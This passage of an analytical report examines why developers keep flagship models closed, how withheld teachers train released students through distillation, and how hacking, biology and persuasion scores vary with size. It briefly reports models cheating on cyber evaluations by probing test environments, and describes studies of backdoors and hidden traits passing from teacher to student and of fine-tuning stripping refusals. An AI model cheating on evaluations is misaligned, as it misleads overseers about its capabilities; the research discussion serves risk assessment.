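| Meta, Muse Wonder | Paying customers | Unknown | Not for Wonder; Meta did open the older Muse Spark 1.2 | No | Security and performance, without detail | Income, with safety possible |
| Alibaba, Max models | Paying customers | Unknown | Perhaps in August, not in November | No | None | Income in August, unclear in November |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | Paying customers, some with their own copy | Unknown | Unknown | No equal pair; the larger Large 3 was open | None | Income |
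| Google, Gemini | Paying customers | Unknown | No | Unknown | Unknown | Income, weakly |

Meta, Alibaba and Mistral have each kept a model closed that was apparently no larger than one they published, so a size limit doesn't explain their decisions well. Google's record provides little evidence either way, because the company keeps the sizes of its large Gemini models secret.

Nobody outside the companies can rule out that they kept their largest models closed because of unpublished safety tests. On the public record, income is the better explanation, mainly because it needs no assumptions about unpublished results to account for what the companies sell, whom they charge and how they write their licences.

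### How far to trust the comparison

The developers' silence about safety counts for less than it seems to. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that safety and income are equally likely as the motive. The observer also assumes that a company with a safety motive would announce it 60 percent of the time, and that a company seeking income would claim a safety motive 10 percent of the time. The company says nothing about safety. The probability that it is seeking income is then

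0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4) ≈ 69 percent.

If legal caution means that companies with a safety motive announce it only 20 percent of the time, the figure falls to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53 percent, and the silence provides almost no evidence. Such caution is plausible because a company that calls its own model dangerous has to explain why it still sells access to it, and victims of a later attack could quote the statement in court. All four companies face similar pressures, so their silence does not amount to four independent pieces of evidence.

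A public safety statement would not prove much either, because it is easy to make and flatters the company. Actions that cost the company money are more informative. Moonshot made its product less capable by reducing the model's hacking ability, though it may also have hoped to avoid restrictions. Turning away paying customers for a flagship model would be stronger evidence of a safety motive.

A company may also have both motives. Its most capable model is often the one that customers will pay the most for and the one that could do the most harm. Its executives may have had commercial and safety reasons that were each enough to justify closing it, in which case the decision had no single true motive.

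Closing a model for money still keeps the weights away from attackers, but the protection is less reliable because it depends on the model's market value. Suppose a rival publishes a model that matches a closed flagship in coding but is much weaker in biology. The flagship's price falls, and a developer interested only in income may publish it, giving the public a biological capability that the rival's model did not have. A developer concerned about safety would keep the flagship closed even though this no longer earned much.

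## How a withheld large model trains the released small ones

A developer that keeps its flagship closed can still use it to train the smaller models it publishes. Meta trained Maverick partly on the outputs of the withheld Behemoth, and in 2026 it trained the open Muse Glimmer on data from its closed Muse Spark models. The safety argument for closing a flagship assumes that nobody can bring the published models up to a dangerous level. Training them on a stronger model's outputs, known as distillation, moves them toward that level before release. The protection gained by closing the flagship therefore depends partly on how much of its ability the smaller models have already acquired.

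### Soft targets

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Ordinary training raises the probability of the token that actually came next in a text, which is called a hard target. In distillation, the small model (the student) learns from the probabilities that the large model (the teacher) gave to all the tokens. These probabilities are called soft targets.

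Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the method distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and others. They argued that the probabilities a teacher model assigns to wrong answers contain useful information. Given a photograph of a BMW, a good image classifier assigns a tiny probability to "garbage truck", but a far smaller one to "carrot". A student model trained on both probabilities learns something about how cars, trucks and carrots are related, which the label "BMW" alone does not convey.

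Suppose a text begins "Take the tablets with" and only three tokens can follow. The last two columns show how far one training step pushes the student's score for each token. This push equals the target minus the student's probability.

| Next token | Teacher | Student | Push if the text says "water" | Push from the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 0.7 | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| food | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
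| milk | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

With the hard target, "water" is the only right answer. The student would need many similar texts to learn that "food" follows about a fifth of the time, but the soft targets give it that figure at once.

The usual measure of the distance between teacher and student is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With p for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's,

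D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

= 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2)

≈ 0.2355 − 0.0811 − 0.0693 ≈ 0.085 nats.

A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits. The divergence is zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly. It isn't symmetrical, so swapping the two models changes it to about 0.092. Some methods use this reverse form, which more strongly discourages the student from choosing tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability.

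A confident teacher may put nearly all its probability on one token, leaving the others too close to zero to affect training. Hinton and colleagues dealt with this by adding a temperature, T. A model computes a raw score zᵢ, called a logit, for each token and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T).

Normally T is 1. At T = 2 the teacher's probabilities flatten from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, and the student's to 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26. The divergence shrinks to 0.025, so the formula multiplies it by T², or 4, which brings it back to about 0.098. The full loss combines both kinds of target:

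loss = (1 − α) × (−ln q of the actual token) + α × T² × D(p‖q),

where α sets the weight of the teacher and the divergence uses the flattened probabilities. With α = 0.5, T = 1 and "water" as the actual token, the loss is 0.5 × 0.693 + 0.5 × 0.085 ≈ 0.39.

Hinton and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's soft targets, at a temperature of 20, it made 74.

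### Probabilities, text and the student's own attempts

A developer can pass a large model's abilities to a smaller one in several ways. The most direct is to run the large model, called the teacher, over existing text and train the small model, the student, on the teacher's probabilities at every token. The two models need matching vocabularies, and the developer has to pay to run the teacher over all that text.

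Alternatively, the teacher writes answers to a set of questions and the student trains on them as ordinary text. This is easier to organise and works even if the two models have different vocabularies, but the student sees only one token at each position. In the tablets example, it would see "water" in about seven answers out of ten and would have to infer the teacher's probabilities from many samples.

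A student model trained only on a teacher's good answers isn't trained to recover from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token. If the student makes an arithmetic slip in the third line of a solution, the teacher's probabilities show how the stronger model would continue from there.

### The Llama 4 and Gemma recipes

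Meta trained Maverick partly on the probabilities predicted by Behemoth, the teacher model. Meta calls this codistillation because it computed most of these soft targets while it was still training Behemoth. It ran Behemoth separately only on new data added for Maverick. The loss combined soft and hard targets, and the weight given to each changed during training.

Producing all the targets in separate runs would have taken Meta about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than five times the compute used to train Maverick.

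Meta reported "substantial quality improvements" from codistillation but gave no scores for a version of Maverick trained without it. *The Batch*'s summary, *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, lists the distillation details as undisclosed. The announcement shows that Behemoth helped train Maverick, but outsiders cannot tell how much of Maverick's ability came from it.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) states that all four sizes of Gemma 3 model learned from a teacher model's probabilities during pretraining.

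| Gemma 3 model | Training tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2 trillion |
| 4 billion | 4 trillion |
| 12 billion | 12 trillion |
| 27 billion | 14 trillion |

Storing a probability for each of the vocabulary's roughly 262,000 tokens at every position would be impractical. For the 27-billion-parameter model, it would take more than 7 million terabytes at two bytes per probability. Google instead sampled 256 tokens at each position, about a thousandth of the vocabulary, favouring those to which the teacher gave higher probabilities. It set the rest to zero and rescaled the sampled probabilities to add up to one. This keeps the main alternatives but loses most of the very small probabilities that Hinton and colleagues found informative.

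After pretraining, Google distilled the models again, this time from a large instruction-tuned teacher, and then used reinforcement learning. Google does not name either teacher in its report. A closed Gemini model is the obvious candidate, since Google designed Gemma 3 alongside the Gemini models and gave it the Gemini 2.0 tokenizer.

### Qwen3 and the cost of reinforcement learning

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the best published figures on what distillation saves. Alibaba trained its two largest Qwen3 models, with 32 billion and 235 billion parameters, in four stages after pretraining, including reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. It trained six smaller models, with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, using a shorter process it calls strong-to-weak distillation. The smaller models first trained on answers from the larger ones, then wrote their own answers, which one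 of the two larger models scored token by token.

The Qwen team compared distillation with reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-parameter model that had finished the first phase. They continued training it separately with each method, using only mathematics and coding questions.

| | First phase only | With reinforcement learning | With on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 55.0 | 67.6 | 74.4 |
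| AIME 2025 | 42.8 | 55.5 | 65.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 42.0 | 52.9 | 60.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 55.6 | 61.3 | 63.3 |
| GPU hours | – | 17,920 | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results on every test at a tenth of the cost. That figure excludes the cost of training the teacher model, which a developer with a finished flagship has already paid.

The team also tested whether distillation taught the student to solve problems it could not solve before, by giving it 64 attempts at each question. The share of questions it solved at least once rose from 90.0 to 93.3 percent on AIME 2024 and from 83.3 to 86.7 percent on AIME 2025, while reinforcement learning left both unchanged. Each test has 30 questions, so each increase is one more question solved. This is weak evidence that distillation adds new abilities, though there is strong evidence that it makes existing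 ones more reliable.

Both Qwen3 teachers have open weights, so Alibaba did not need a withheld model for this method, and outsiders can repeat it with the same teachers. If the teacher were closed, only its developer could freely run the token-by-token phase.

### Recipes since Qwen3

The method remained in use after Qwen3, and the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two phases for small models that also process images. The team also had an early version of the 235-billion-parameter model try each reinforcement-learning question 16 times and discarded the questions it never solved, so the large model affected what other models practised on even when they did not copy its answers.

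Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes both pretraining and later training as similar to Gemma 3's, except that Gemma 4 also reasons before answering. Google probably kept using distillation, but the report does not describe the process, the teacher or the targets.

A student can also overtake its teacher on a narrow task. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) tested a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on logic puzzles about who is lying. Its 8-billion-parameter teacher solved 64.5 percent of them. The student's training collapsed midway under standard on-policy distillation and it stayed below the teacher's score, but it passed that score with the study's new method. A developer therefore cannot assume that a teacher's test score is an upper limit for its students.

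### When a stronger teacher stops helping

A better teacher does not always produce a better student. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied this at Apple with students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They measured each model's loss, its average error in predicting text, and fitted a formula that predicted a student's loss to within about 1 percent. In simplified form it is

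student's loss = L + M × (A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ)ᶜ,

where L is the teacher's loss, N the student's parameter count and D the number of tokens it trains on. A, B, a, b and c are constants fitted to the experiments. M is a factor that grows as the teacher gets better relative to the student.

A stronger teacher lowers L but raises M, because the student finds it harder to imitate. Suppose, using invented figures, that a teacher with a loss of 2.4 leaves its student 0.2 behind, at 2.6. A teacher at 2.2 leaves the student 0.3 behind, at 2.5, which is better. A teacher at 2.0 leaves it 0.55 behind, at 2.55, which is worse than with the middle teacher. Researchers call this effect the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues found that it depends on how well each model can learn, including how long it trains, and not only on the models' sizes.

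Google DeepMind saw a related effect while developing Gemma 3. A small teacher produced the better student in short training runs, but the large teacher did in long ones. A released model that trains on trillions of tokens can therefore use a stronger teacher than short experiments would suggest. However, Busbridge and colleagues tested no model above 12.6 billion parameters, so their results may not apply to a teacher as large as Behemoth.

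Busbridge and colleagues found that ordinary training matches or beats distillation when given enough data or compute. A developer that wants only one small model and has no teacher does better to use all its compute to train that model directly. Distillation is worthwhile when the teacher already exists or has other uses, such as serving customers. This suits a developer that withholds its flagship, since it can sell access to the large model and also use it to train the small ones.

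Training the teacher can take a very large share of the compute. By the 6ND estimates, Behemoth accounts for about 96 percent of the compute Meta used to train Behemoth and Maverick.

### Reasoning transfers more easily than facts

Small students keep much of their teachers' reasoning ability, up to a point. The table gives Qwen3 scores with reasoning turned on for one of the two teachers, the 235-billion-parameter model, and for five students.

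| Total parameters | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench v5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 235 billion | 85.7 | 71.1 | 70.7 |
| 14 billion | 79.3 | 64.0 | 63.5 |
| 8 billion | 76.0 | 62.0 | 57.5 |
| 4 billion | 73.8 | 55.9 | 54.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 48.3 | 40.1 | 33.2 |
| 0.6 billion | 10.7 | 27.9 | 12.3 |

The 4-billion-parameter student has less than a fiftieth of the teacher's parameters but reaches 86 percent of its score in competition mathematics. On GPQA Diamond's four-option questions, the smallest student scores barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The table doesn't show how much distillation contributed to these scores, because they also reflect each model's pretraining.

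Factual knowledge follows a different pattern, as Google's own scores for Gemma and Gemini show on MATH (competition problems) and SimpleQA (short factual questions).

| | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 55.6 | 89.0 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| SimpleQA | 9.2 | 10.0 | 24.9 | 44.3 |

Between models of the same size from two Gemma generations, the mathematics score rose by more than 33 points and the factual score by less than one. Gemma 3 nearly matched Gemini 2.0 Pro in mathematics, but its factual score was less than a quarter as high. Google changed much else between the generations, so distillation is only part of the explanation. A small model is probably also unable to store that many facts, even if its teacher can.

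*Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2026) compared 1-billion-parameter students trained with and without a teacher on the same data. When the student started from scratch, moderate distillation improved both reasoning and factual recall. When the student had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens, distillation still improved reasoning but slowed the learning of new facts.

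The cause was the teacher's uncertainty. Teachers are confident about the next step of a calculation but much less so about an obscure name or date. The student learns the easier facts early. By the end of pretraining, it had learned 67 percent of the facts the teacher was most sure of and 5 percent of those the teacher was least sure of. For the remaining facts, the teacher spreads its probability over many answers, which cut the push towards the right answer to about half of what ordinary training gives.

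He and colleagues largely solved the problem by using the teacher only for tokens where the teacher was confident and ordinary training for the rest. The student's reasoning score was then 71 percent higher than with ordinary training, while its factual recall was only one percentage point lower. This gap in recall disappeared after the later training that turns a model into an assistant. A developer can therefore pass on reasoning ability without reducing factual recall, but the student mostly has to learn the rarest facts from the training text.

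### Dangerous abilities

A dangerous ability combines reasoning with knowledge. Planning an attack or working out why an experiment failed is mostly reasoning, which transfers well through distillation. Rare technical details are the kind of fact that distillation transfers poorly. This is only limited comfort, since users can often find missing facts with a search tool, while missing reasoning is harder to replace. The point about technical details is also an inference, because He and colleagues tested trivia rather than hazardous knowledge.

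Meta's Llama 4 announcement and the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 reports do not compare a student's hazardous knowledge with its teacher's, so they do not show whether that knowledge transfers. Google DeepMind tested Gemma 3 with multiple-choice questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards and judged its knowledge to be low. Without the teacher's score, we cannot tell whether the knowledge failed to transfer or the teacher had little of it. The Gemma 4 report presents its safety results as policy violations and gives no score for hazardous knowledge.

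Muse Glimmer comes closer to allowing a comparison, because Meta rated its chemical and biological risk lower than that of the first Muse Spark without safeguards. By those ratings, distillation did not pass on all of the larger model's risk. But Meta published no rating for a model of Glimmer's size trained without Muse Spark data, so nobody outside the company can tell whether distillation raised Glimmer's risk within the permitted range.

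An experiment by Hinton and colleagues suggests that leaving dangerous subjects out of the distillation data may not be enough to keep the student model from learning them. They removed every picture of a 3 from the student's training set and kept the teacher's soft targets for the other digits. The student misclassified 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test, mainly because it had learned that the answer "3" was very rare. After the researchers corrected the one setting responsible, it recognised 98.6 percent of them. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher assigned to pictures of other digits.

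The transfer worked unusually well for handwritten digits because they share shapes. A teacher's probabilities for cookery texts are unlikely to contain a method for making a pathogen. A student is more likely to pick up dangerous knowledge from harmless text on a closely related subject, as with ordinary and dangerous microbiology, or finding and exploiting software flaws. Gemma samples 256 tokens from the teacher's probabilities, which should also weaken the effect by discarding most of the smallest ones.

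A direct test would train identical students with and without the dangerous teacher and compare their scores. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) uses a suitable design to study backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger. The study planted backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma teacher and checked that they fired on at least 99 percent of triggered prompts and at most 0.5 percent of normal ones. It then trained some 1-billion-parameter students with the teacher's probabilities, some with text alone and some with no teacher. Repeating the experiment with hazardous knowledge instead of backdoors would show how much of that knowledge a student gets from the teacher and how much it would have learned anyway.

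### Refusals

A student model learns its teacher's refusals only if the training data includes requests that the teacher refuses. Mathematics and coding questions, like those in Qwen's comparison, include few such requests. Codistillation during pretraining also transfers little refusal behaviour, because developers mostly teach models to refuse after pretraining. Distillation can therefore make a student much more capable without making it more likely to refuse harmful requests.

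Developers therefore train the student itself to refuse. Google did this with Gemma 3, using example answers and human feedback. But fine-tuning can remove these refusals. The problem-solving skills the student learns are harder to separate from its usefulness, and an attacker does not want to remove them.

### Hidden traits

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up a trait from training data that seems unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. For example, they instruct a teacher model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune the student on the rest. The student then names cats much more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

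Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for a few animals in an open Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. If it were common, a developer could pass on a flaw from its closed flagship to its released models, and inspecting the training data would not reveal it.

Later work suggests the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues report that another team found it depends on the few tokens where the teacher's choice differs from what the student would have predicted. When the team left these tokens out of training, the effect vanished.

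Nief and colleagues then varied the method of fine-tuning. The earlier experiments on open models used LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small add-on. A higher rank lets the add-on change the model more. When the teacher model had a preference for wolves, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves was 1.0 percent at rank 2, 50.4 percent at rank 32 and 10.3 percent at rank 512, compared with 8.9 percent before fine-tuning. When they trained all the weights, as developers do in pretraining, the effect disappeared.

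It also depended on the instructions that came before each question. At rank 32, removing Qwen's standard opening instructions at test time cut the share of wolf answers from 50.4 to 12.9 percent.

The word "artifact" in the title slightly overstates the evidence. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues could not check whether their explanation covers the models where the effect was most reliable. They also tested mostly harmless preferences, such as animals, trees and bands.

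In these experiments, the teacher and student start as copies of the same model, and Cloud and colleagues did not see the effect between different base models. Maverick and Behemoth are different networks, as are a 27-billion-parameter Gemma and a much larger teacher. Subliminal learning from number lists is therefore unlikely to pass traits from a closed flagship to its smaller relatives.

Ordinary imitation is a more likely way for a student model to pick up its teacher's biases. Busbridge and colleagues warn that a student inherits these biases even if its training text is unbiased. They did not test this, but it follows from the method, because the student is trained to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to the text. If the teacher assigns higher probabilities to answers that favour one political side or recommend insecure code, the student learns to do the same.

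### What closing the teacher still withholds

Withholding the flagship keeps back the knowledge the students had no room for, the performance they could not match, and the means of producing more students. With the teacher's weights, an outside team could generate soft targets on any subject, including those the developer had avoided, and repeat Qwen's on-policy training on a small model of its choice. Without them, the team could use reinforcement learning, but by Qwen's figures that would take about ten times as much compute and give a weaker result. Withholding the teacher therefore has a real benefit, especially in biology, where the developer may have kept sensitive material out of the students' training.

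When a developer publishes student models, it releases what they learned from the flagship, even if the flagship stays closed. Meta never released Behemoth, but anyone who downloaded Maverick has a model that Behemoth helped to train, and Meta cannot take it back. A developer that closes its flagship because of a dangerous test result therefore has a particular reason to test every student trained from it, including after malicious fine-tuning. If a student fails, the developer can retrain it from a safer teacher, but this only helps if it hasn't yet published the weights.

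## Dangerous capability measured across model sizes

The safety argument for closing the largest model assumes that dangerous capability rises with size within a family. The cleanest way to test this is to train several sizes of one family on the same data with the same methods, then give every size the same questions, tools and time. If scores rise with size, little else can explain the increase.

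Published comparisons seldom isolate the effect of model size, because developers usually compare a new model with its competitors. For example, Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares a coding model with Qwen3-Coder, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Maverick on biology and chemistry tests, and finds that it scores about the same or lower. This helps in judging marginal risk, but the four models come from three developers and differ in data, training method and date as well as size.

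Figures from CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, show how large those other effects can be. On the Cybench hacking exercises, DeepSeek's R1 scored 16.7 percent, its update R1-0528 scored 35.5 and the later V3.1 scored 40.0. All three have the same number of parameters, so the whole gain came from changes in training. In the same results, OpenAI's gpt-oss scored higher than Kimi K2 Thinking on Cybench, 49.5 to 40.0, although Kimi has about eight times as many parameters. Kimi scored higher on CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on known flaws in web software, 50.5 to 42.2.

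Model names can be a poor guide to the effect of size on capability. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4-Pro on 285 difficult hacking challenges, on which GPT-5.5 scored 71 percent and GPT-5.4 mini 32 percent. GPT-5.5 is presumably the larger model, but it is also a newer version, so the 39-point gap can't be attributed to size alone. V4-Pro, the largest model in its own family, scored an estimated 32 percent, the same as GPT-5.4 mini.

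Models in the same family rarely differ only in size. Google trained the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on seven times as many tokens as the 1-billion-parameter one. Anyone who wants to use size as a rule for models not yet built needs to separate the effect of size from the effect of more training data. A developer deciding which finished Gemma model to publish can test each one instead.

### Persuasion, the best-controlled case

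Political persuasion is a milder danger than a biological weapon, but researchers have studied the effect of model size on it more carefully. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, talked with a model instructed to change their mind, and rated the statement again. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group. Several of them work at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which notes that *Science* later published the study.

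To isolate the effect of scale, the team took open models from the Qwen 1.5 and Llama 3 families, with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, and trained each for conversation on the same 100,000 examples. Among these models, every tenfold increase in pretraining compute added 1.83 percentage points of persuasion, with a 95 percent interval of 1.42 to 2.25. The control is good but imperfect, because Llama 3 was pretrained on several times as much text as Qwen 1.5.

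Among models that companies had finished with their own private methods, the estimated gain was only 0.32 points. Its interval ran from −1.18 to 1.85, so the data are compatible with no effect of scale at all. The four strongest of these models show why. (The compute figures are outside estimates, because the developers do not disclose them.)

| Model | Estimated pretraining compute | Persuasive effect |
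|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 11.76 points |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 10.51 points |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 9.05 points |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 8.62 points |

Grok-3 used about twelve times the compute of GPT-4o, yet in persuasiveness it falls between two versions of that model, which differed by 3.5 points in a direct comparison. From the trend across all their models, Hackenburg and colleagues predict that a hundredfold increase in compute would add slightly less, 3.19 points. Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence added 2.29 points over simply asking it to be persuasive, which is more than a tenfold increase in compute would add.

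The team also tried to make a small model more persuasive. They trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind, and used it to choose among at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. With this help, the effect of Llama 3.1 8B rose from about 6 points to about 9, as high as that of the older GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 405B used about 51 times as much compute as the 8B model, so by the 1.83-point trend it should lead by

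1.83 × log₁₀(51) ≈ 3.1 points.

The added training therefore improved the 8B model about as much as a fiftyfold increase in compute would have. But a version of GPT-4o picked the replies, so someone with only the 8B weights and a laptop could not reproduce the result. The result is better evidence about a system built around a small model than about the small model alone.

### Cyber tasks

DeepSeek's V4 family allows a fairly clean comparison of cyberattack capability across model sizes. V4-Flash and V4-Pro belong to the same generation and were trained on almost the same number of tokens, but V4-Pro has 5.6 times as many total parameters and 3.8 times as many active ones. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's report on a later model in the smaller size tier, gives scores for all three models.

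| Test | V4-Flash | V4-Pro | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 76.7 | 83.3 | 88.1 |
| SEC-Bench Pro | 30.9 | 56.4 | 62.8 |
| ExploitGym | 1.8 | 5.4 | 15.3 |

Within the V4 generation, the larger model, V4-Pro, scored higher than V4-Flash on all three tests, but the size of the gap depended on the test's difficulty. V4-Pro's score was 9 percent higher on CyberGym, the easiest test, and three times as high on ExploitGym. A developer that tested only with CyberGym might conclude that model size hardly matters.

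That order lasted only until September, when V4.1-Flash beat V4-Pro on all three tests. A rule that kept the Pro tier closed and opened the Flash tier would therefore have released a stronger attacker than V4-Pro one version later. DeepSeek in fact opened both tiers. On ExploitGym, V4.1-Flash still scored well below the closed GPT-5.6 Sol's 33.7.

Larger models also score higher in other comparisons within families. *DefenderBench* (2025), a set of attack and defence tasks, gives GPT-4.1 a score of 63.9, GPT-4.1 mini 58.9 and GPT-4.1 nano 47.5. OpenAI does not publish their parameter counts, but the names indicate their order of size. The pattern is less consistent across families, as the open-weight Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters scored 71.8, higher than all three.

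*Cyber-Zero* (2025) likewise reports that scores on hacking exercises rose consistently with model size, and that training on recorded attempts improved the models further. Before that training, Qwen3-32B solved 65.9 percent of the tasks in the InterCode-CTF collection and 5.0 percent of those in Cybench. The same model can therefore look dangerous or harmless depending on which test is used to set the threshold.

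Some of the scores may also reflect cheating. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. DeepSeek restricted internet access and removed leftover files that might contain answers, but still saw models look for flaws in the test environment. If larger models are better at cheating, it would exaggerate the effect of size, though neither organisation has shown that they are.

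### Biology and chemistry

The standard public test of hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It tests background knowledge and leaves out the most sensitive information. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) used WMDP to test five sizes of Llama 3, from 1 to 405 billion parameters, and five of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion. It found that the difference in dangerous capability between models with and without their safeguards grew with size. This directly supports the first premise for the kind of danger that developers worry about most.

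The widest recent comparison on biology covers models from different families. In November 2026 the American company Reflection published its first open-weight model, Beam, which has 501 billion total parameters. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tests Beam and 12 other open models under the same conditions. Most of the biology tests come from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. The table compares Beam with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and with the best result among all 13 models.

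| Test | Human experts | Beam | Kimi K3 | Best of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33 | 48.5 | 59.3 | 59.3 |
| Advanced biology problems | 14 | 37.9 | 47.9 | 47.9 |
| Practical virology | 21.1 | 52.0 | 50.5 | 56.4 |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 31 | 61.0 | 60.0 | 61.0 |
| WMDP chemistry | – | 62.4 | 77.0 | 78.2 |

(The expert figures are rough guides, since most of the experts answered only questions from their own fields.)

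Kimi K3 has 5.6 times as many parameters as Beam and scores at least 10 points higher on general biology and on chemistry. It scores slightly lower on the two tests closest to work with dangerous viruses. Those tests have 107 and 100 questions, which gives each score a sampling error of about 5 points, so the two models are roughly level. Size might still matter for virology within a family, but a larger model from a different family doesn't necessarily score higher.

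Of the five tests, the pathogen test makes it hardest to decide where to draw a danger line. All 13 models scored between 48.3 and 61.0, while the experts scored 31. A developer that withheld every model with expert-level answers on this test would have to withhold even the smallest, Meta's 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer, along with models almost a hundred times larger. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports a similar result from a year earlier, when every model OpenAI tested on 350 virology questions, some of which relied on images, scored above the average human baseline of 40 percent.

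Scores on such tests can overstate or understate a model's capability. A model may score higher because its training data contained similar questions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) adds that models can solve some tests on genetic sequences from simple statistics, such as length, without any useful biological skill. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) warns that its own tests may understate the risk, because its researchers did not prompt the models as skilfully as a determined attacker might.

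Reflection also made one controlled comparison of model sizes, which measured refusals rather than knowledge. It gave the same safety training to an earlier 100-billion-parameter model and a 501-billion-parameter one. On a preliminary test, the larger model wrongly refused about half as many harmless requests, but its score for handling harmful ones fell by 3.1 percent. Larger models may be easier to make useful without being safer, at least when the safety training is unchanged.

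### What a small model can gain without growing

Further training can outweigh a large difference in size. *CyberFactory* (2026) describes a Qwen 3.5 model that researchers trained further on real software flaws. Its score rose by 28.5 points, ending 14.8 above GLM-5.2 and 6.4 above Kimi K2.7, so it had started 13.7 points behind the first and 22.1 behind the second. The researchers wanted to help defenders, but attackers can also use the ability to find and demonstrate flaws. The other two models did not get the same training, so the result does not show that the Qwen model would still score higher if they had.

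More computation at the time of use also helps. According to DeepSeek, as cited in *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026), V4-Flash approaches V4-Pro in reasoning when it has more tokens to think with, but stays behind on tasks that need wide knowledge or long sequences of actions. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), success on Cybench rose with the money and tokens spent on each task, but extra spending brought no meaningful improvement on a test of defensive work. Cheap computation would favour attackers if that difference holds up elsewhere, but two benchmarks are weak evidence that it does.

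Repeated attempts can raise a model's score much higher when the model is inconsistent. On one of the Beam report's harder biology tests, in which an agent tries to get DNA designs past security screening software, Beam averaged 27.9 percent and ranked eleventh of 13. Taking the best of three attempts on each item raised its score to 51.6 percent and its rank to fifth. The test had only ten items, and an attacker benefits from extra attempts only if they can tell which one was good. Even so, the ranking of models can depend on how many attempts the tester allows.

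### One family, ranked

A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. *Encyclo-K* (2025), a test of general knowledge across academic subjects, has scores for seven sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. It covers a wider range of sizes in one recent family than the cyber and virology results do, but it doesn't measure dangerous capability.

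| Qwen3 model | Active parameters | Score | Rank by total | Rank by active | Rank by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.6 billion | 16.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.7B | 1.7 billion | 18.3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4B | 4 billion | 23.6 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 14B | 14 billion | 30.8 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 30B-A3B | 3 billion | 31.6 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 32B | 32 billion | 37.3 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| 235B-A22B | 22 billion | 43.3 | 7 | 6 | 7 |

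Spearman's formula for the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d the difference between a model's two ranks. By total parameters every difference is zero, so ρ = 1. Seven models would fall into exactly this order by chance only once in 5,040 times. By active parameters the squared differences add up to 8, and

ρ = 1 − (6 × 8) / (7 × 48) ≈ 0.86.

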